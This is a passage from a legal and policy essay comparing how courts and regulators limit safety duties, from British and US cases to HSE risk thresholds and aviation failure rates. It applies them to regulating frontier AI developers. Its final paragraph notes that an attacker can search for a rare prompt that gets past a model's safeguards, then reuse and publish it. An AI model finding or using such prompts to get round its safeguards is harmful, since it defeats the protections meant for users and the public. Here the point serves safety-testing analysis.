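In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that sections 2 and 3 describe a result, so prosecutors need only show that the defendant failed to achieve it. Shaun Riley had died on a Lancashire farm when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load. His employer, the main contractor and a director argued that the prosecution should have to identify exactly what they had done wrong. The Lords rejected this and upheld the convictions. Lord Hope thought an injury at work would normally be enough to show that the defendant had failed to achieve the result, after which the defendant must prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. But he also said the Act is concerned with material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones.

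*HTM* and *Chargot* are compatible. A firm may rely on evidence that an accident was unlikely, but it has to produce that evidence itself. If Parliament used the same structure for AI developers, a developer could not keep quiet and wait for a regulator to discover which test it had failed to run.

The Supreme Court unsettled the meaning of "safe" in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Workers in the knitting industry had lost some of their hearing after years of exposure to noise mostly between 85 and 90 decibels, and an official 1972 code had treated 90 as the limit. By three votes to two, the judges held that "safe" had to reflect the standards of the time, so ordinary employers who had followed the code were not in breach.

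Lord Mance, in the majority, also thought that reasonable practicability involved much the same considerations as ordinary negligence. He called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on words that required the employer only to do all that was reasonably practicable. His criticism has some force, since the statute does not contain the word "gross". But the employers had already won on the meaning of "safe", so the remark was arguably unnecessary to the result. Lawyers still disagree about whether it binds other courts, and HSE still applies the older test.

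### The challenge from Brussels

European Union law cast doubt on whether Britain could limit the duty to what was reasonably practicable. A 1989 directive on safety at work gave employers "a duty to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect" of their work, without the word "reasonably". It let member states exclude or limit employers' responsibility only for unusual and unforeseeable events beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided with all due care. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the European Commission argued before the Court of Justice that the 1974 Act made an exception the directive did not allow.

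The Commission read the directive as making an employer responsible for any harm to workers' health, however careful the employer had been, unless the narrow exception applied. Britain's limit let an employer avoid responsibility in other cases by showing that a precaution would have cost too much. The British government replied that the directive required employers to prevent accidents but did not require that they be liable without fault when prevention failed.

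Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, took a narrower view of the duty than the Commission. He thought the directive required employers to prevent or reduce foreseeable risks as far as possible, keeping up with technical progress, but not to eliminate all risk. That duty is less than a guarantee but could still be stricter than Asquith's test, because a precaution may be technically possible even when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

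The Court dismissed the action in June 2007. It found that the directive imposed a general duty of safety but did not specify a form of liability, so Britain did not have to make employers liable without fault. The Commission had built most of its case around liability after an accident, and had not shown that the British limit let employers do less to prevent accidents than the directive required.

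The Court decided only that the Commission had failed to prove its case. It did not decide whether an employer may refuse an effective precaution because of its cost. People therefore overstate the ruling when they cite it, as they often do, as European approval of the British test.

European trade union researchers have criticised the clause for this use of cost. The employer pays for the precaution and weighs its cost against the risk, while the worker bears whatever risk is left. They can also point to the directive's preamble, which says that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. HSE's rules address part of this criticism, since a firm cannot reject a precaution because it is unable to afford it, or merely because it costs more than it is worth. Section 40 also makes the firm justify its choice. But the rules do not remove the conflict of interest. Workers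 have little chance to challenge the employer's figures before an accident, and since 2013 they have generally been unable to sue for breach of safety regulations afterwards.

Britain's rules for major industrial hazards, such as chemical plants and large fuel stores, also implement a European directive, but their wording is stricter. Operators must take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Read literally, this could require a measure however much it costs. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in a footnote that it regards the requirement as equivalent to reducing the risk of a major accident to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

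That reading is practical, because no operator could take every measure that might prevent an explosion, and inspectors can use a method they already know. But the regulator has added a limit based on cost that the drafter left out. An operator who relies on HSE's footnote is reasonably safe from HSE enforcement but has no guarantee that a judge would agree. Someone living beside the plant also can't discover the real standard by reading the regulations.

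### The argument over nuclear power

Union critics think that ALARP gives cost too much weight. The latest criticism came from a government taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading. It concluded that nuclear regulators and companies had given cost too little weight.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry concentrates on the "as low as" in "as low as reasonably practicable" and neglects the rest. Companies treat regulators' guidance as a list of requirements. Each new reactor can add to what inspectors regard as good practice, so the standard can rise even if the risk has not. Companies often add another safety feature because that seems easier than persuading the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the main nuclear safety regulator, that they do not need it.

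The Taskforce gives two examples from ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese-American design. In the first, some inspectors challenged the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit from Sizewell B, a British reactor of a fundamentally different design. One suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the company had spent considerable time and money on the dispute. In the second, the designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

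The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by successfully arguing for less demanding earthquake protection.

The Taskforce also objected to gross disproportion itself. It reported that nuclear practice uses a factor of 10 for a proposed installation at the highest level of risk that ONR would normally accept, falling to 1 at the level where inspectors stop pressing for improvements. For the guard in the earlier example, these factors would give cost ceilings of £400,000 and £40,000. The Taskforce found the case law inconsistent, quoted Lord Mance and recommended new regulations requiring precautions to be proportionate to the risk. A decision-maker would consider the type of hazard, its likelihood, how many people it might harm and how badly, the cost and difficulty of the precaution, and any official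 guidance. They would also consider whether the precaution might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, presents the proposal as a way to give effect to Lord Mance's remark.

That last consideration would be a real change, because HSE's method counts the burden on the firm, and the Taskforce acknowledges that ALARP does not explicitly include an activity's wider benefits to society. There is a good case for counting those benefits, since people may breathe more fumes from burning gas if a reactor is not built. But almost every developer thinks its own activity is desirable, and the proposal does not specify how much weight desirability should carry.

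The examples support the criticism of inspectors' habits better than the proposed change to the legal test. The Taskforce describes some of the fuel-pool alternatives as grossly disproportionate, so the existing test already did not require them. If the filters brought negligible benefit at great expense, it probably did not require them either. The problem in both cases was that people treated good practice as compulsory or did not want to argue. A new definition might give companies more confidence to resist, but clearer guidance could achieve much of the same effect without weakening the bias towards safety.

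Ministers accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle. They had already published interim guidance on applying ALARP in the industry, *Ways of Working* (2025). But their plan for the legal test is less clear than the Taskforce's. In *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas the Taskforce wanted to stop using it as the test. The government also promised to consult industry and trade unions in the summer of 2026, finish any changes by the end of the year and avoid reducing protection for workers or the public. The last promise will be hard to keep if the new definition removes a margin that regulators now apply.

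The government also announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May 2026. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a barristers' analysis, notes that ministers gave very little detail. It says the Bill may need to amend the 1974 Act or create a power to change the test, and warns that the reform could affect every high-hazard industry under the Act.

*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, with some clarifications of how to define risk more than 90 days late. ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. In its new policy, it emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. It has also consulted on the principles that inspectors use to assess safety cases, the structured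 arguments that operators submit to show that a plant is safe enough. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026).

In September, ONR and the Environment Agency sent ministers their plans for speeding up decisions (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). In late November, the deadline for the whole programme was still the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

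Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex doubt the premise of the reform. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government has relied on assumption instead of evidence, played down safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Their last point points to a gap in the Taskforce's test, because a decision-maker who may weigh a reactor's benefits against a safety measure also needs to know whether something less dangerous could provide the same electricity.

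Any change to gross disproportion would matter most for the most dangerous installations. At the lower end of ONR's range, the factor is already 1, so the law would require about as much as before. At the upper end, where the factor is 10, a strict balance of cost against benefit would reduce the maximum the employer in the guard example must spend from £400,000 to £40,000. The Taskforce's wording does not require so large a cut, because it allows decision-makers to consider the level of risk, but it includes no figure to replace the 10.

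## Courts that read a limit into duties that state none

Parliament put the words "reasonably practicable" into the 1974 Act, but for major industrial hazards HSE had to supply the limit itself, in a footnote. When a duty has no stated limit, or only a vague one, judges in other countries have often read it down, which means interpreting it more narrowly than its literal words. Their reasons differ, and so does who bears the burden of proof.

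### "Safe" and "adequate" in American law

Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, and high doses cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. A 1970 Act required OSHA, when regulating toxic substances, to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", even after a working lifetime of exposure. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any dose of a carcinogen to be safe, so it had to set the lowest limit industry could meet without ruin.

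Most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that figure but thought the data were too poor to produce a better one. Employers faced costs of about $266 million for equipment and roughly $200 million for the first year of operation.

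In the Benzene case (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, though the five disagreed on why. Justice Stevens's leading opinion relied on a separate section that defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He thought "safe" did not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. A one in a billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water would not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be.

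Stevens found support in the debates. An early draft had protected workers from "any" impairment of health, and Senator Dominick asked how employers in Florida were supposed to meet that standard, given the mosquitoes. The Senate changed "any" to "material". Stevens also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own theory. It did not require medical tests for workers exposed to less than 0.5 parts per million, although it believed that some of them were at risk.

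The *Benzene* decision is a weak example of a court rescuing industry from an impossible duty, because Congress had already limited the duty to what was feasible and OSHA had found an exposure limit that industry could meet. Stevens was troubled that the regulator could impose enormous costs for benefits it could not estimate. *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards* reports that a year later the justices declined to make OSHA weigh costs against benefits. Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible. The limit in *Benzene* therefore depends on the size of the risk, whereas under the British test the cost of removing the risk also matters.

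The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court in Washington, considered the role of cost in a case about nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". In 1985 the NRC made a rule that it would generally order improvements to plants it had already licensed only if the benefits justified the costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost.

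The judges accepted part of that argument in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). They repeated the remark about "risk-free" from *Benzene* and held that adequate protection almost certainly leaves some risk. But the NRC must decide what is adequate without considering cost, and must then impose it on every plant, whether or not the owner can afford it. The NRC may consider cost only when it requires more than adequate protection. The same court took a similar two-step approach to air pollution that summer in its vinyl chloride ruling.

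The judges quoted an earlier decision in which the regulator had said that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". This is a good answer to the British Taskforce, which wanted to consider how desirable an activity is when deciding how safe it must be, because need may be a reason to accept a risk but does not reduce it.

The court struck down the 1985 rule because it let the NRC consider cost when defining "adequate". According to the NRC, its 1988 replacement expressly excluded cost from that definition, and ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) records that the court upheld it. The NRC cannot license a plant without finding that it gives adequate protection, but to order anything beyond that, it must produce an analysis showing that the improvement is substantial and worth the money. The weakness is that "adequate" has no numerical threshold, so an outsider can't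 tell whether officials privately considered cost when they chose the level.

### Naming the missing precaution

The 1970 Act also imposes a general duty on employers to provide workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure. In 1971, O. C. Smith, a foreman on a motel site in Virginia, was riding on the running board of a loader when its engine stalled and it swerved off a ramp. He jumped, and the loader fell on him. The company had a policy against such rides, and Smith's supervisor had stopped four or five employees from taking them in the previous two years. A federal commission fined the company $300.

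The company appealed to the D.C. Circuit in *National Realty and Construction Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1973). The word "free" is absolute, and Judge Skelly Wright accepted that it did not mean "reasonably free". But he was sure that Congress had wanted a duty that employers could meet, and no employer can wholly eliminate hazards that come from how people behave. A reckless or suicidal worker may get round even the best safety programme.

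Wright limited the duty through the word "recognized". He concluded that Congress did not intend unpreventable hazards to count as recognised ones. Misconduct is unpreventable if it is so bizarre that conscientious safety experts would not plan for it, or if they would broadly agree that the methods needed to stop it were too untested or too expensive. Employers must completely exclude all other misconduct. This reading of "recognized" is strained, because people can recognise a danger they cannot prevent. Wright might have done better to say openly that he was limiting "free".

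Wright thought Smith's ride was probably preventable, but he still cancelled the fine because the Labor Department had never explained what the company should have done differently. The commission had suggested warning signs, written rules and automatic dismissal, but only after the hearing, when the company could no longer present evidence in response. Wright required the government to name the missing measures and to show that they were feasible and would have materially reduced the risk. Otherwise, he warned, inspectors could find violations almost everywhere and choose whom to punish.

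The High Court of Australia reached a similar result in *Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010). State law required every employer to "ensure" the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. A separate section gave the employer a defence if it proved that compliance was not reasonably practicable. Graeme Kirk knew little about farming and left an experienced manager, Palmer, to run his company's farm. In 2001 Palmer drove an all-terrain vehicle carrying steel down a steep slope instead of using the road. The vehicle overturned and killed him. The state's Industrial Court convicted Kirk and the company on charges that alleged, in general terms, poor systems of work, training and supervision.

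The High Court quashed the convictions. It reasoned that an employer breaks such a duty by failing to take a particular measure, which the prosecutor must identify. If the charge names no measure, the employer can use the defence only by proving that every conceivable precaution was impracticable. Once the prosecutor names a measure, the employer still has to prove that taking it was not reasonably practicable.

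Two years earlier, in *Chargot*, the House of Lords had held that under a law with nearly the same structure, prosecutors need prove only that the employer failed to achieve the result. The British rule helps when a worker has been injured or killed and the employer holds all the records, while the Australian rule protects an employer who has no idea what he did wrong. The difference would be large for a regulator investigating an AI developer, because under *Kirk* it would first have to learn enough about the developer's work to identify the missing test or safeguard. That seems fair to require before a criminal conviction, provided the regulator has strong powers to obtain documents.

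New South Wales replaced the law with effect from 2012. The new duty applies "so far as is reasonably practicable", and prosecutors must prove the whole offence.

### The limits of knowledge

In the 1970s German engineers planned a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if the applicant took every precaution against damage that "existing scientific knowledge and technology" showed to be necessary. They granted the first permit in 1972, and a farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. An appeal court thought that parliament should have decided on such a dangerous technology in more detail, and it referred the matter to the Constitutional Court. Other German judges were also demanding a great deal of the industry at the time, and a Freiburg court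 had insisted on "absolute safety" (discussed in Lawrence (1989), *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, a study of the constitutional law of nuclear risk).

The Constitutional Court upheld the Act in a 1978 decision, translated as *Kalkar Case 1*. It held that the Act allowed no residual damage but did allow residual risk, the risk that remains after all required precautions. The authorities could therefore license a reactor without absolute certainty that no accident would happen. The judges wrote that some uncertainty "resides in the nature of human knowledge", since every estimate rests on past experience and new experience may correct it. If parliament had to exclude every danger to life with certainty, the state could hardly license any technology. The judges added that all citizens must bear the uncertainty that remains beyond the threshold of "practical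 reason".

Lawrence reports that this yardstick drew criticism. A licensing official cannot tell from "practical reason" whether one accident in 10,000 years is rare enough. But the court's limit is narrow. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it must be. The duty is limited only by scientific knowledge, so if scientists know that a precaution is necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence. A frontier AI developer under a similar rule could not obtain permission by arguing that nobody has yet invented a safeguard against a danger that researchers have already identified.

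An applicant must satisfy the authorities that it has taken the precautions, but a citizen who alleges some further danger must give a coherent scientific account of how it would cause harm. In 2010 the court considered a complaint that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, might create black holes that would destroy the earth. Kersten (2012) reports in *A Farewell to Residual Risk* that the court applied the *Kalkar* principles and said that current science must completely rule out a disaster of "apocalyptic magnitude". The judges nevertheless rejected the complaint because the complainant had given no such account. When a catastrophe has never occurred, the outcome of a case can therefore depend heavily on which side must explain how it would happen.

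### Softening a duty that judges had created

Serge X worked for several years in the 1950s and early 1960s for Ferodo, a manufacturer that used asbestos. In 1997 he developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He sought extra compensation for his employer's "inexcusable fault", and his family continued the claim after he died. In *Société Valeo contre Consorts X* (2002) and a group of similar cases, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, made such claims much easier to win.

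In *Cass. Soc. 28 février 2002 n°99 18.389* (2002) and other cases, the court held that the employment contract places the employer under a safety obligation of result. A breach was inexcusable fault if the employer knew or should have known of the danger and had not taken the necessary measures. Judges then extended the obligation from industrial disease to passive smoking, bullying and violence at work. In a 2010 harassment case, they found an employer in breach even though it had taken steps to stop the harassment.

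An Air France cabin attendant who had flown back from New York on 11 September 2001 had a panic attack in April 2006 on his way to join a flight. He later sued the airline for failing to protect his mental health. The airline showed that medical staff had met the crew on their return, day and night, and had offered to refer them to psychiatrists. Doctors had declared him fit four times between 2002 and 2005.

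He lost that part of his claim. The Cour de cassation (2015) held that an employer does not breach its duty if it proves it took all the measures listed in two articles of the Labour Code. One requires "necessary measures" to ensure safety and protect physical and mental health, including prevention, information and training. The other sets out principles such as avoiding risks, assessing those that remain and tackling them at their source. The full court adopted the same rule for asbestos in *Arrêt n°643 du 5 avril 2019 (18-17.442)* (2019). A summary by the legal publisher Éditions Dalloz (2019) explains that a worker's exposure does not automatically prove a breach. By that September, the Cour de cassation (2019) was citing the rule as its settled case law.

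The judges in the Air France decision still spoke of an "obligation of result", but the employer could now meet it by effort. The employer must prove what it did, so the worker kept one advantage of the old rule. The outcome is close to Britain's, though the French list has no express test of cost. Both countries were applying the 1989 directive that the Commission had failed to enforce against Britain in C-127/05.

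The EU Court of Justice divided the burden in the same way for data security. In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published personal data on more than six million people. One of them sued for about €510, saying she feared blackmail and other misuse. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to take "appropriate" measures to "ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk". The Bulgarian court asked the EU court whether the breach alone proved that the agency's measures were inadequate.

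In C-340/21 (2023), the judges held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. The regulation requires organisations to manage the risk of breaches rather than eliminate it. It also lets an organisation show that its measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if any breach proved otherwise. But the organisation bears the burden of proof, and it can't avoid paying compensation merely because criminals carried out the attack. The decision is a mild example of reading down, since "appropriate" was already in the text and the regulation lists cost among the relevant factors. It is valuable for its rule on proof, which meant that the taxpayer did not have to discover how the agency had configured its servers.

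### States that must ensure what other people do

The Law of the Sea Convention gives states the "responsibility to ensure" that the seabed mining companies they sponsor obey the rules in international waters. A government can pass laws and send inspectors, but it cannot control every company. Nauru, a small Pacific state, wanted to sponsor a company but feared liabilities it could never pay. Its questions led the International Seabed Authority to request an advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

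The judges replied in 2011 that "ensure" created an obligation of conduct. A state had to use adequate means and do its utmost to obtain the company's compliance, but it did not have to achieve compliance in every case. The Convention's text supported this reading, because it excuses a state from liability if the state has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to secure compliance. The effort required can rise as knowledge improves and is greater for riskier activities. A claimant must prove both the damage and its link to the state's own failure.

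This means that if the state has done enough and the company can't pay, nobody compensates for the damage. The judges recognized this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. A court that reads down a duty of result without arranging another source of compensation leaves the loss with the victim, as Britain did when it took away the postman's claim.

Customary international law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, but no single state can guarantee a stable climate, because the harm comes from everyone's emissions together. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated the duty as one of conduct but called the standard of diligence "stringent", given how serious the threat is. What a state must do depends on the science and on its own capabilities, and it includes regulating private companies.

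Some climate duties, such as submitting a national plan, remain duties of result. But under the duty to prevent harm, emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, so a state that alleges a breach has to show a failure of diligence. To get compensation, it must also show a sufficiently direct and certain link between that failure and its loss. The opinion is useful because it treats obligations of conduct as demanding, although "stringent" will mean little until a court applies it to a particular government.

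### Four reasons, and the complaint about democracy

The judges in these cases gave four kinds of reason, and each supports a different limit. Stevens and Wright relied mainly on purpose, saying that Congress had wanted significant or preventable dangers removed. That argument depends on the evidence of purpose, and a legislature can defeat it with clearer words. Fairness to defendants, which mattered most in *Kirk* and in Wright's ruling on proof, justifies telling an employer what it should have done, but it does not show that the employer should be allowed to do less. The EU judges relied on absurdity, because without a limit the organisation's right of reply would have been useless. The German court relied on the limits of knowledge. This argument is the hardest for a legislature to answer, because no wording can produce certainty, but it is also the narrowest, since it excuses only what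 nobody could have known.

Most of these cases also differ from the railway and factory cases because the result depended on other people, such as a reckless foreman, a hacker or a mining company, or on a danger that nobody could measure. In *Taylor*, the company could measure the drawbar. *Stark* does not fit this pattern, because the judges enforced an absolute duty over a crack that nobody could have found. But they were deciding who should pay for one injury, and the wording had a long history of strict interpretation.

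Justice Marshall's dissent in *Benzene* is the best-known objection to reading such limits into statutes. Citing *TVA v Hill*, he said that judges must not distort a statute to suit their own views of good policy, and that voters and legislators should correct an unwise law. Congress knew that scientists did not fully understand carcinogens, and it had told OSHA to act on the best available evidence. He argued that by demanding proof that a risk was significant, the majority placed "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

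His point about uncertainty is strong. Stevens replied that OSHA did not need scientific certainty, could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and need not wait for deaths. Later events partly supported Stevens, because OSHA produced proper risk estimates in 1987 and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, though workers had waited nine years for it.

Justice Rehnquist offered a way to avoid rewriting the law. He agreed that the Court should strike down the benzene limit, but he thought Congress had avoided choosing between lives and money by writing "feasible", a word that senators had understood in different ways. He would have struck out the provision where no safe level was known or achievable, and left Congress to decide. This respects the responsibility of elected legislators, but it would also have removed protection from the workers who most needed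 it until Congress agreed.

The usual defence of reading down is that the legislature can still change the law. German politics gives this some support. The *Kalkar* judges had said that parliament must reconsider if new dangers appeared, and it did so after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Kersten describes how it shut eight reactors that August and set closing dates for the rest. It acted on the advice of a commission which thought that the accident had changed people's perception of the risk more than the risk itself. The Kalkar reactor never went into operation.

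A better argument for reading in a limit is that the text often pointed towards one already. The Australian law included a defence, the Convention an exemption and the privacy regulation the word "appropriate". In France, the objection applies instead to the strict reading, because the Labour Code required only "necessary measures" and judges had made the duty one of result. Marshall's objection is strongest in *Benzene*, because Congress had chosen a limit, feasibility, and the justices added another.

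Even when courts are justified in reading a limit into a duty, the people bound by it can wait years to find out what it requires. Graeme Kirk learned what "ensure" meant almost nine years after the accident. If a legislature uses the same word for AI developers, it can expect judges to find a limit in it, but it can't know in advance whether they will base that limit on significant risk, preventability or the state of scientific knowledge, or which side they will require to prove it.

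## The view that law should state a tolerable level of risk

An engineer who reads "adequate protection" or "practical reason" still doesn't know how rare a disaster has to be. Some regulators therefore prefer a number. A rule might forbid a plant to expose any neighbour to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. The public can then see that some risk remains, whereas they might take "safe" to mean that there is none. A number also holds every firm to the same limit, and outsiders can compare a firm's risk estimate with that limit and dispute the estimate.

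### Three zones of risk

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. HSE stated that "nil risk" does not exist, although some experts had argued that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all. It also distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep reducing it, while people who accept a risk are content to take it more or less as it is.

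The model has three zones. In the top zone, the regulator rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the firm can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the middle zone, the firm must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom zone, the regulator usually doesn't require the firm to reduce the risk further.

HSE based the boundaries on risks that people already ran. For workers, it set the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, because that was about the most that any large group in British industry ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. For the public, it divided that figure by ten, giving a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The bottom zone covered risks below 1 in a million a year, which is roughly the risk of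 electrocution at home, a risk that does not make people change how they live. For new nuclear power stations, the regulator adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public, following another inquiry.

One objection to this method is that miners may put up with a risk because they have no better job available, so their behaviour is poor evidence that the risk is fair.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the model to other industries and conceded that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work. The reasonable practicability test therefore still determines what most firms must do, and a firm can break the law even when its risks are far below the upper limit.

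The 2001 document also gave a figure for disasters, which is the closest precedent for frontier AI. It treated the risk of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure came from a study of the plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Ministers had judged the risk from those plants just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the figure might not suit different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, which is a reason not to copy it directly into an AI statute.

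HSE called these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, and none of them is a legal rule. Public feeling sometimes overrides them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. In June 2025 HSE was moving the model to new web pages and did not intend to change the principles behind it.

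British law did set binding numerical limits on some hazardous substances in workplace air. Employers had to keep exposure below a maximum and then reduce it further where reasonably practicable. An inspector could check compliance by sampling the air, much as the railway in *Taylor* could measure its drawbars. No instrument measures the probability of a disaster, which is a good reason to treat limits on that probability differently from limits on exposure.

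### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in attaching a probability to a legal duty. American rules require that any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, engineers should not expect such a failure during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type, and its calculated probability should be about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limits are looser for less serious failures, at about one in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a "major" one, which might cause minor injuries.

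The billion comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

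1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The number regulators still use therefore rests on two rough estimates and a convenient assumption. The FAA defends the number by pointing to the safety record of aircraft whose designers combined it with other rules.

A manufacturer can't fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so it estimates the risk from the design. Suppose a pump fails once in a million flight hours and its backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken without anyone noticing. If the two faults are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion per hour. Engineers can learn how often a pump fails from years of service on other aircraft.

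Multiplying the two parts' failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if one event can disable both. Engineers must look for shared causes, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error. They must also assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it seems, and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA does not accept the calculation alone, and a low calculated probability does not make a design acceptable if experience shows that the failure can happen.

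This method works much less well for software. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but software fails because of design mistakes, and two copies of the same program contain the same mistake. The FAA accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, so it allows manufacturers to rely instead on a disciplined development process, which is more rigorous when a fault would be more serious. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults. An AI model is much more like software than like a pump, so aviation is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

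### How many tests would be enough

Suppose that a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, she looks for the value of *p* that would have given her only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, it is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. She therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. If she sees one failure, she needs about 4.7 million trials in total. To show that the rate is below one failure in a billion flight hours, she needs three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

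In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Extrapolating from one program's debugging record, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

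Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should think it as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000. To be much more confident, she needs other evidence, such as the record of similar products or a mathematical proof about the design. Littlewood and Strigini thought each kind of evidence helped, but that all of it together still fell well short of supporting a one-in-a-billion claim for complex software.

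AI developers have the advantage of being able to run a model millions of times without waiting years or risking a crash. Three million clean trials may be feasible, but they might not prove enough. If people send a model a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. To show that the model would fail less than once a year, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion clean trials. It would also need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous answer. If its automated checker misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift in ordinary software: fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that marked the results.

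The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and that assumption fails when someone attacks the model. Suppose that one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards. Random testing measures the average failure rate and will almost certainly miss that prompt. But an attacker searches for the prompt that works, and once he finds it, he can use it every time and publish it for others.

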